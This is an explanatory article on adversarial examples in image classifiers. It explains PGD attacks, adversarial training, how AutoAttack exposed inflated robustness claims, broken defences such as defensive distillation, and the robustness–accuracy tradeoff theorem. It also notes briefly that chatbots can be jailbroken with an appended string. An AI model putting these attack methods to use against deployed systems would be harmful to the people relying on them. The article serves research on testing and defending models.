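# The Robustness–Accuracy Tradeoff and Non-Robust Features: How a Hidden Subproblem Changed Adversarial Robustness Research

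## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and output a label with a degree of confidence. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading network labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, the same network labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

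Carlini concedes that guacamole threatens nobody. The example bears on AI safety because the network looks fine until someone goes looking for trouble. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidence about ordinary photographs, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data and a sham elsewhere. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in plain words, then answers it once the user appends a strange string of characters, has the same weakness. Malice is only part of the worry. Carlini's argument is that a deliberate attacker gives a good estimate of the worst case: if somebody trying hard to cause a failure cannot do it, bad luck alone probably won't either. (This holds only if the attacker is competent, which turns out to be a serious condition.)

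### The perturbation budget and the two accuracies

A digital colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually define "slightly" by capping how much any single value can change. The size of the largest change is called the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the cap on it is the perturbation budget, written ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

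Each change is small, but the attacker may alter every value at once by up to 8 steps, each in whichever direction does most harm. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. With 17 whole-number options for each value, a single image has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted variants, too many to check. Attacks can also succeed with much smaller changes. In the field's best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues moved each value by the equivalent of one step, and the network classified a panda as a gibbon (the labels appear in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)).

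Researchers also use other budgets, and scores under different budgets are not comparable. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual figure is 4/255. Some researchers instead cap the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line length of the whole change, typically at 0.5 when colour values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7, so 0.5 is a much tighter limit. A small rotation exceeds both caps because it changes many pixel values a lot, even though no person would relabel the picture because of it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the choice of permitted changes "a domain specific question". The 8/255 convention rests on the assumption that no change of that size alters what the picture shows.

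Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a standard model, meaning one trained only for clean accuracy, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images.

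### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that image-label pairs come from. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The formula has no term for images that are close to $x$ but not identical to it.

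Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change δ within the budget. The formula takes the most damage that any permitted change can do to each image, averages it over all images, and minimizes that average by adjusting the network's parameters. Adversarial training does this by training the network on worst-case altered inputs generated during training. If the average were close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network, whichever method an attacker used.

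The inner maximum is hard to find because the loss around an image has many separate peaks, and no known method reliably finds the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had nearly the same height. They conjectured that one decent search would therefore do about as well as any other gradient-based search. Their evidence was experimental, and they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

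Their search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss; the attacker is really climbing.) One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Training computes how the loss responds to each parameter, whereas the attack holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss responds to each colour value. These responses make up the gradient $\nabla_x L$. Suppose a random starting nudge has moved the red value from 120 to 125. If a little more red would raise the loss, the attack adds a fixed amount α, say 2, and the value becomes 127. If a little more red would lower the loss, the attack subtracts 2. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and changes the other 3,071 values at the same time, each by its own sign. The projection Π then returns any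 value outside the budget to the nearest limit. A second upward step would take the red value to 129, and the projection would bring it back to 128.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps to alter each training image, then trained the network on the altered image instead of the original. They generated new alterations each time an image was reused, because the network had changed since the previous ones were made. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with ten steps, now a common number, takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

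With ordinary training, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images (its clean accuracy) but had essentially no resistance to attack. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, but it classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a twenty-step attack. This loss of clean accuracy alongside a gain in robust accuracy is the robustness–accuracy tradeoff.

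The measured drop in clean accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, criticizes the field for routinely reporting a defended model's clean and robust accuracy without an undefended model's clean accuracy. Across 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, he found an average clean accuracy of 87.49%. That is 12 points below the best standard model, at 99.5%, but only 7.6 points below standard models with the same or a similar architecture. The 7.6-point gap comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method, although Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for more than half of the models.

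### Why a measured score is an upper bound

The 45.8% figure illustrates the basic difficulty of measuring robustness, which is that the result depends on how strong the attack is. The same network kept 56.1% accuracy against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty.

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one proves very little, because a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computing the true figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, which means that no efficient general method is known. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but usually a loose one. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard has both a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one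 of 32.64%, so the true figure lies in that narrow range. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Without a certificate, the bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

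Many evaluations overestimated robustness because they used PGD with a poorly chosen step size, or with a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can round the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust only because the attack can't make progress.

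As a remedy, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. The first is PGD with an automatic step size. The second replaces the usual loss with one that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs, and targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters a lot, since one model in the retest kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack alone but 0% against the second alone.

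RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which its maintainers run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). They exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an input. According to Croce and colleagues, such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without adding much real robustness. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, a sign that the gradients were misleading. This warning was prompted by a model whose paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and giving Square Attack 30 starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

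Whenever an outside attack beats AutoAttack, the leaderboard records the lower number. The MeanSparse method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to its design cut that to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. (Bunzel cites the AutoAttack figure, so both numbers are in use.) Another entry, based on neural differential equations, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. These are exceptions; for most adversarially trained networks on the list, the AutoAttack score and the best known score agree to within a few hundredths of a point, so the ranking is fairly trustworthy for such models.

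Reported robust accuracy deserves much less trust when it comes from a novel defence's own developers. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that combines a network's internal signals at several noisy resolutions, appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 11% with standard attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a smaller budget. Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%, then increasing the number of steps lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Repeated attempts and a second kind of attack brought it to zero.

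### Robustness as a case of slow research

An unforeseen subproblem is necessary work that is missing from a research plan because nobody has yet recognised the question. Forecasts made before its discovery are therefore likely to be too short. Adversarial robustness is a convenient place to study this effect because the task is narrow, the scores are public, and the work on deep networks has a clear starting point in the 2013 paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues ended their 2017 paper expecting that further work in the same direction, with larger networks, would produce robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. A year later, Tsipras and colleagues asked whether a robust classifier must give up accuracy that an ordinary one keeps, even with unlimited data. The earlier plan did not include that question. Carlini counts more than 9,000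 papers in ten years, with very limited progress. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe the problem as unsolved and offer it as a cautionary tale for AI alignment.

In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, stood at 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

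## The view that adversarial examples are a defect of training

Researchers first explained adversarial examples as a flaw in the network and its training. On this view, the images and their labels are fine, and a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but ordinary training fails to find it because the usual objective doesn't reward robustness. A good enough fix should then reduce clean accuracy very little. It might even improve accuracy, since a network that stops making bizarre mistakes near its training images could also make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

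### Rare pockets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) speculated that adversarial images are so improbable that test sets don't contain them, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies next to almost every ordinary image. Similarly, a real number picked at random is almost certainly not rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as you like.

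*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) spells out the analogy with a toy classifier that labels a number "plus" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "minus" otherwise. On randomly drawn numbers, it matches the sensible rule (plus for positive, minus for negative) with probability one, so it would pass any ordinary test. Yet every number has mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to it. The pocket idea is therefore coherent, but it doesn't explain why a deep network would learn anything so peculiar. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks, meaning roughly that the output can change sharply between one training image and the next.

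The same researchers had found that an image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the networks often give the image the same wrong label. This also counts against the idea, because pockets that were accidents of extreme non-linearity should turn up in different places in different networks.

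The first attempt at a fix looked promising. Szegedy and colleagues continually added new adversarial examples to the training data of a small digit-reading network, and its error rate on ordinary test digits was below 1.2%. A network of the same size that used only weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, had an error rate of 1.6%. However, finding each adversarial example took a lot of computation, so the method wasn't yet practical.

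### Many small pushes in one direction

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues (Szegedy among them) proposed nearly the opposite cause, which was that networks are too linear. Their argument starts from the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each of an image's $n$ colour values by a weight, adds up the results and treats the total as a score for, say, "cat". If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image $x$, the score becomes

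$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

With a budget of ε per value, the attacker does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every one of the $n$ changes then pushes the score upward, and the total gain is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

On CIFAR-10 there are 3,072 values and ε is about 0.031. Suppose every weight has size 0.05. Each change then moves the score by only 0.0016, but 3,072 of them together move it by 4.8. If the score started at −2, which the usual conversion turns into a 12% probability of a cat, it ends at 2.8, or 94%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the pushes mostly cancel. Its typical effect is about 0.09, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55. (The weights are invented for the illustration. Real classifiers for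 bigger images may have smaller weights, so the gain needn't grow in step with $n$.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation budget was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

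Deep networks aren't linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The researchers reasoned that an attack which treats the whole network as linear, and so needs only one step along the sign of the gradient, should still cause many errors. In their test, a maxout network, a type of deep network then in use, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

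The linear account also offers an explanation for why the same adversarial image fools many networks. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same perturbations work on all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing the maxout network's adversarial digits to two simpler classifiers, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When these classifiers also made a mistake, the linear one chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the non-linear one 54.3% of the time. The difference is decent evidence for a shared linear component, but 54.3% is still far above what unrelated errors would give, and they said that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

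The strict form of the account turned out to be wrong. It requires an image and its adversarial version to lie within one linear piece of the network. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A looser form can tolerate some nonlinearity, as long as the effects of the small input changes still roughly add up. But if the nonlinearity is concentrated in the direction that attacks exploit, linearity is at best part of the cause.

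### Why the flaw looked fixable

The linear account ties the vulnerability to the property that makes networks trainable. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that tension and hoped that better optimization methods would remove it "in the long run." They regarded "the knowledge of this flaw as an opportunity to fix it" because a deep network can at least represent a robust solution. A linear classifier can't stay flat around each training image and also give different answers to different images, but a deep network with enough units can approximate any function, including one that does both.

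Their results with adversarial training supported this. The one-step attack took little computation, so they could generate new adversarial examples throughout training, and they gave clean and altered digits equal weight in the training objective. The maxout network's error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, which matched the best published result for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels. Error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% to 90%, as expected from the arithmetic.

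So robustness and clean accuracy had improved together. The gain in clean accuracy was small (the larger network classified about 36 more of the 10,000 test digits correctly), but it encouraged people to think of adversarial examples as especially good extra training data. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) traces this view through several early papers, but reports that adversarial training on ImageNet lowered the clean accuracy of a standard 50-layer network from 75.84% to 71.52%.

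The robustness gain didn't hold up well either. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained and tested against the same one-step attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step perturbations, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD did make their MNIST network robust, but its clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. A drop of 0.4 points on an easy dataset is small, but it counts against the hope that robustness would not reduce accuracy.

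### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, explicitly assumed that a network could be made robust without losing accuracy. One of their requirements for any defence was that it should not reduce the network's accuracy, and they ruled out some known techniques on that ground.

Their own method changes the labels. An ordinary label says that a digit is a 7 and nothing else, even when the handwriting makes it look a lot like a 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that such labels push a network into overconfidence and too tight a fit to its training images. So they first trained one network in the normal way and recorded its probabilities, for example 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. Both networks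 turned their raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with a "temperature" $T$:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, so it keeps more information about which classes resemble each other. After training, $T$ is set back to 1.

At $T = 100$, the success rate of the tested attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 1.4 points at any temperature, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes rose. A change to training that took little extra compute seemed to have removed the flaw with little loss of accuracy, as the defect view implied was possible.

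Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks. The original distillation paper had contained a clue, since it credited the method's success to a reduction of the gradient by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. A network trained with its scores divided by 100, and then run without the division, produces scores about 100 times larger than it needs. This rescaling can make the gradient round to zero without changing any decision.

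Carlini and Wagner also connected distillation's failure to the dispute about what causes adversarial examples. Softer labels might have removed the examples if they were blind spots created by overfitting, but there was less reason to expect distillation to help if the cause was local linearity, which Carlini and Wagner thought the evidence favoured.

### One objective and a large enough network

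By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences but agreed little about what any of them guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues' min–max objective gave the defect view its clearest form because it defines a repaired network exactly, as one whose worst-case loss is close to zero. They argued that whether a network could reach such a small loss depended on its size.

They illustrate the point with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of dots. When each dot is replaced with a small square containing all the permitted changes to it, the line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to wind between them. A robust classifier therefore has to be more complicated than one that is only accurate, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

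Their experiments were consistent with this. A very small MNIST network learned to classify digits well under ordinary training, but when they trained it against PGD, it learned nothing and gave every image the same label. As they repeatedly doubled the network's size, the loss on attacked images fell.

They could therefore explain the lost clean accuracy without assuming that robustness and accuracy conflict in the data. A network that is too small can gain robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images, so a larger one should lose less. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tested, and they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". They called the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory".

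Szegedy, Goodfellow, Mądry and their colleagues did not say how many years the work would take. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of an opportunity and of the long run, and Mądry and colleagues wrote "within reach". They were all clearly optimistic, but their optimism can't be turned into a numerical forecast after the fact.

### Thirty of thirty-two

Between 2017 and 2020, three re-evaluations, all co-authored by Carlini, tested 32 published defences and detection methods. They broke 30, though one only partly.

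Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs. All ten failed against an attacker who knew about the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time and had to change the images only 10% more on average.

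This result is particularly hard to reconcile with the pocket idea. If adversarial images lay in improbable regions, some property should distinguish them from ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the distinguishing properties earlier researchers had found came from the particular attacks they used, and that adversarial examples need not have them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that their design made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The two defences they didn't break were both versions of adversarial training.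 Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

Almost nobody tested a defence against attacks designed specifically for it in 2017, but by 2020 such tests were nearly universal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three coauthors broke all thirteen defences they picked from the top machine-learning conferences, even though nearly all had been through such tests. In most cases the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. Before publishing, they showed the attacks to the researchers behind the defences, and all but one group, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

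Tramèr and his coauthors chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, not at random. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the ICLR study covered all the papers that met its criteria, so selection can't explain much of this record.

### Whether the failures count against the view

A defender of the view can reply that these were failures of testing. Tramèr and his coauthors come close to saying this when they describe the fault in the evaluations as "methodological rather than technical", because adequate attacks already existed but the defences' developers hadn't used them properly. They add that some of the underlying techniques may yet improve robustness. In his later slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini jokes that the field can't stop publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads", and says the progress has mostly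 been in knowing how to evaluate them.

The reply is logically correct. A broken defence shows only that one repair failed, not that no repair is possible or that the perturbations exploit anything meaningful. Later work did find some perturbations that carry no useful feature. Bad evaluation also slowed the search for a repair, whichever explanation is right.

This reply also weakens the view, because if the tests were unreliable, distillation and its successors never provided any evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy. The view then has to rest on adversarial training, which survived the testing but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues' appeal to network size could still explain that loss, but it was a prediction about larger networks, and in 2017 nobody had confirmed it. A summary of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial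 Examples* (2026) still credits adversarial training with real robustness, but lists the loss of clean accuracy among its limitations, along with poor scaling to larger models and little protection against kinds of change that weren't in the training.

Some researchers still hope for a repair that needs less computing. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence inspired by biological vision. It shrinks each image to several resolutions, enlarges the copies again, adds random noise at both stages and gives the network all the copies together. It also takes predictions from several intermediate layers and combines them with CrossMax, a rule designed to be harder to manipulate than a plain average. They reported robustness on a par with the best existing models, without adversarial training and with 100 to 1,000 times less computing.

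There were reasons for caution from the start. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks and got an error rate of 91.1%. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had described random noise at test time as one of three sources of obfuscated gradients. When Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the ensemble, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 11%, and they found that misleading gradients had inflated the original results. Mądry and colleagues' network had done far better at the same budget seven years earlier.

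## The view that the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training held up when nearly every other defence broke, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues could blame networks that were too small. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues suggested a less comfortable explanation, which was that the conflict might lie in the data, so that no classifier of any size could be both very accurate and robust. (Their paper first had the blunter title "There Is No Free Lunch in Adversarial Robustness".)

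Tsipras and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples make especially good extra training data by training networks on different numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and then reversed, so that on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones.

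This is the wrong way round for anyone who blames a shortage of data. A loss caused by too few images should shrink as images are added, but this one only appeared once there were plenty. ("Plenty" here means the whole dataset, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 training images.)

The loss in clean accuracy also grew with the perturbation budget. A CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 89.64% after training against changes of up to 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. To check whether this was simply because the network never saw unaltered images, they also trained on half clean and half altered images at 8/255. This raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

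### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

To explain the pattern, Tsipras and colleagues invented a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features, which are just numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

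The first feature matches the label with probability $p$. Each of the other $d$ features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, which is only slightly on the label's side of zero.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the first feature has a clean accuracy of 95%, while one that uses the sign of a single weak feature has 51.2%. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average is therefore centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses its sign is right about 99.9% of the time, much more often than one that uses the first feature.

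Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$. The attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature when the label is +1 and adds 0.06 when it is −1. Each change is small compared with the feature's natural spread of 1, but the centre of the average, measured in the direction of the label, moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that uses this average is now right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign and the classifier that uses it still scores 95%.

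Tsipras and colleagues called the first feature robust and the others non-robust. A robust feature still predicts the label after any allowed change, whereas a small allowed change can reverse what a non-robust feature predicts.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account uses the same arithmetic but attributes the vulnerability to a flaw in the network. Here, averaging the weak features serves the goal of ordinary training, which is accuracy, because those features predict the label. An attack on one classifier will also tend to work on others trained on fresh samples, since they all learn to use the same weak features.

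Accuracy and robustness conflict when the attacker's budget is large enough to overturn the useful signal in the weak features. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features stays two standard deviations on the correct side, and using them gives 97.7% robust accuracy, which is higher than the strong feature gives.

### Why no classifier has both

One might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would escape. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$,

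$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy is at most $19\delta$. So a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The proof needs only the attacker described above, who shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$. After the shift, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the distribution that those of a −1 input had before it, and vice versa.

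In about 9,500 of 10,000 clean inputs, the strong feature matches the label and agrees with the weak features. In the other 500, the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with them. The attack reverses these proportions, so the two kinds of feature disagree in about 9,500 inputs, where the strong one is correct, and agree in about 500, where both point to the wrong label.

The classifier has no way to tell a clean input with disagreeing features from an attacked one, because the numbers it receives have the same distribution in both cases. Suppose it goes by the strong feature on a share $q$ of such inputs. That costs it $500q$ mistakes on clean data and earns it $9{,}500q$ correct answers under attack, or 19 for every mistake. It could also contradict both kinds of feature on a share $e$ of the inputs where they agree, but that is a terrible bargain, costing $9{,}500e$ mistakes to earn $500e$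 correct answers. In general,

$$\text{clean error} = (1-p)\,q + p\,e, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,q + (1-p)\,e$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, the second quantity is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the first, and the theorem follows. A classifier that always follows the strong feature ($q = 1$, $e = 0$) reaches this limit exactly, with 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

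More data can't help, because the proof applies to every possible classifier, including one built by somebody who knows the distribution perfectly. With ordinary training, more data only brings a flexible classifier closer to the one with the highest clean accuracy. In the example, that classifier combines both kinds of feature and gets about 99.95% of clean inputs right, but fewer than 1% under attack.

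This separates the result from another of the same year. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had described a dataset on which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, but where a classifier can be both accurate and robust given enough examples.

### Why ordinary training misses the robust classifier

The invented dataset allows a decent robust classifier, the one with 95% clean and robust accuracy. Theorem 2.2 concerns which classifier training finds. It covers a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalizes narrowly correct predictions as well as mistakes, and it assumes $p \le 0.975$ and $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ must be at least 0.04, so the example above falls slightly short. Under these assumptions, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, even with unlimited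 data. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ on both measures.

At $\eta = 0.04$, the average of the weak features is wrong about once in 30,000 inputs, while the strong feature is wrong at least once in 40. Ordinary training therefore puts most of the weight on the weak features. Under attack, each weak feature points the wrong way on average. Any weight on it then increases the loss, so adversarial training sets all those weights to zero. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that improvements in ordinary training were unlikely to produce robustness on their own.

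They looked for the same behaviour in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

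That result matches the theory well, though the task was very easy and the model very simple. One complication they pointed out is that some weak correlations in a finite dataset are pure chance, like a slight excess of heads in a run of coin tosses, and an ordinary classifier uses those too. Relying on chance correlations is a fault that more data would fix.

### Splitting robust error in two

If the conflict is real, a defence that loses some clean accuracy hasn't necessarily failed, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) expressed that decision as an adjustable number.

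They began by splitting up the robust error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted change. This includes every input that it already gets wrong without a change. The remaining errors are inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary (the surface where its answer switches) that a permitted change carries them across. No input belongs to both groups, so

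$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error, or one minus clean accuracy, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack were on images that it otherwise classified correctly.

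The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a tradeoff, since both terms could be zero. To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues took points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and cut the line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes. Its natural error is 0%, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%, so it is less accurate but more robust.

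Neither error can be minimized directly, because counting mistakes gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the robust error made of smooth terms, and proved that no bound of that kind could be tighter for all datasets at once. The bound suggested a training method, TRADES, which for a network $f$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{x'} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big]$$

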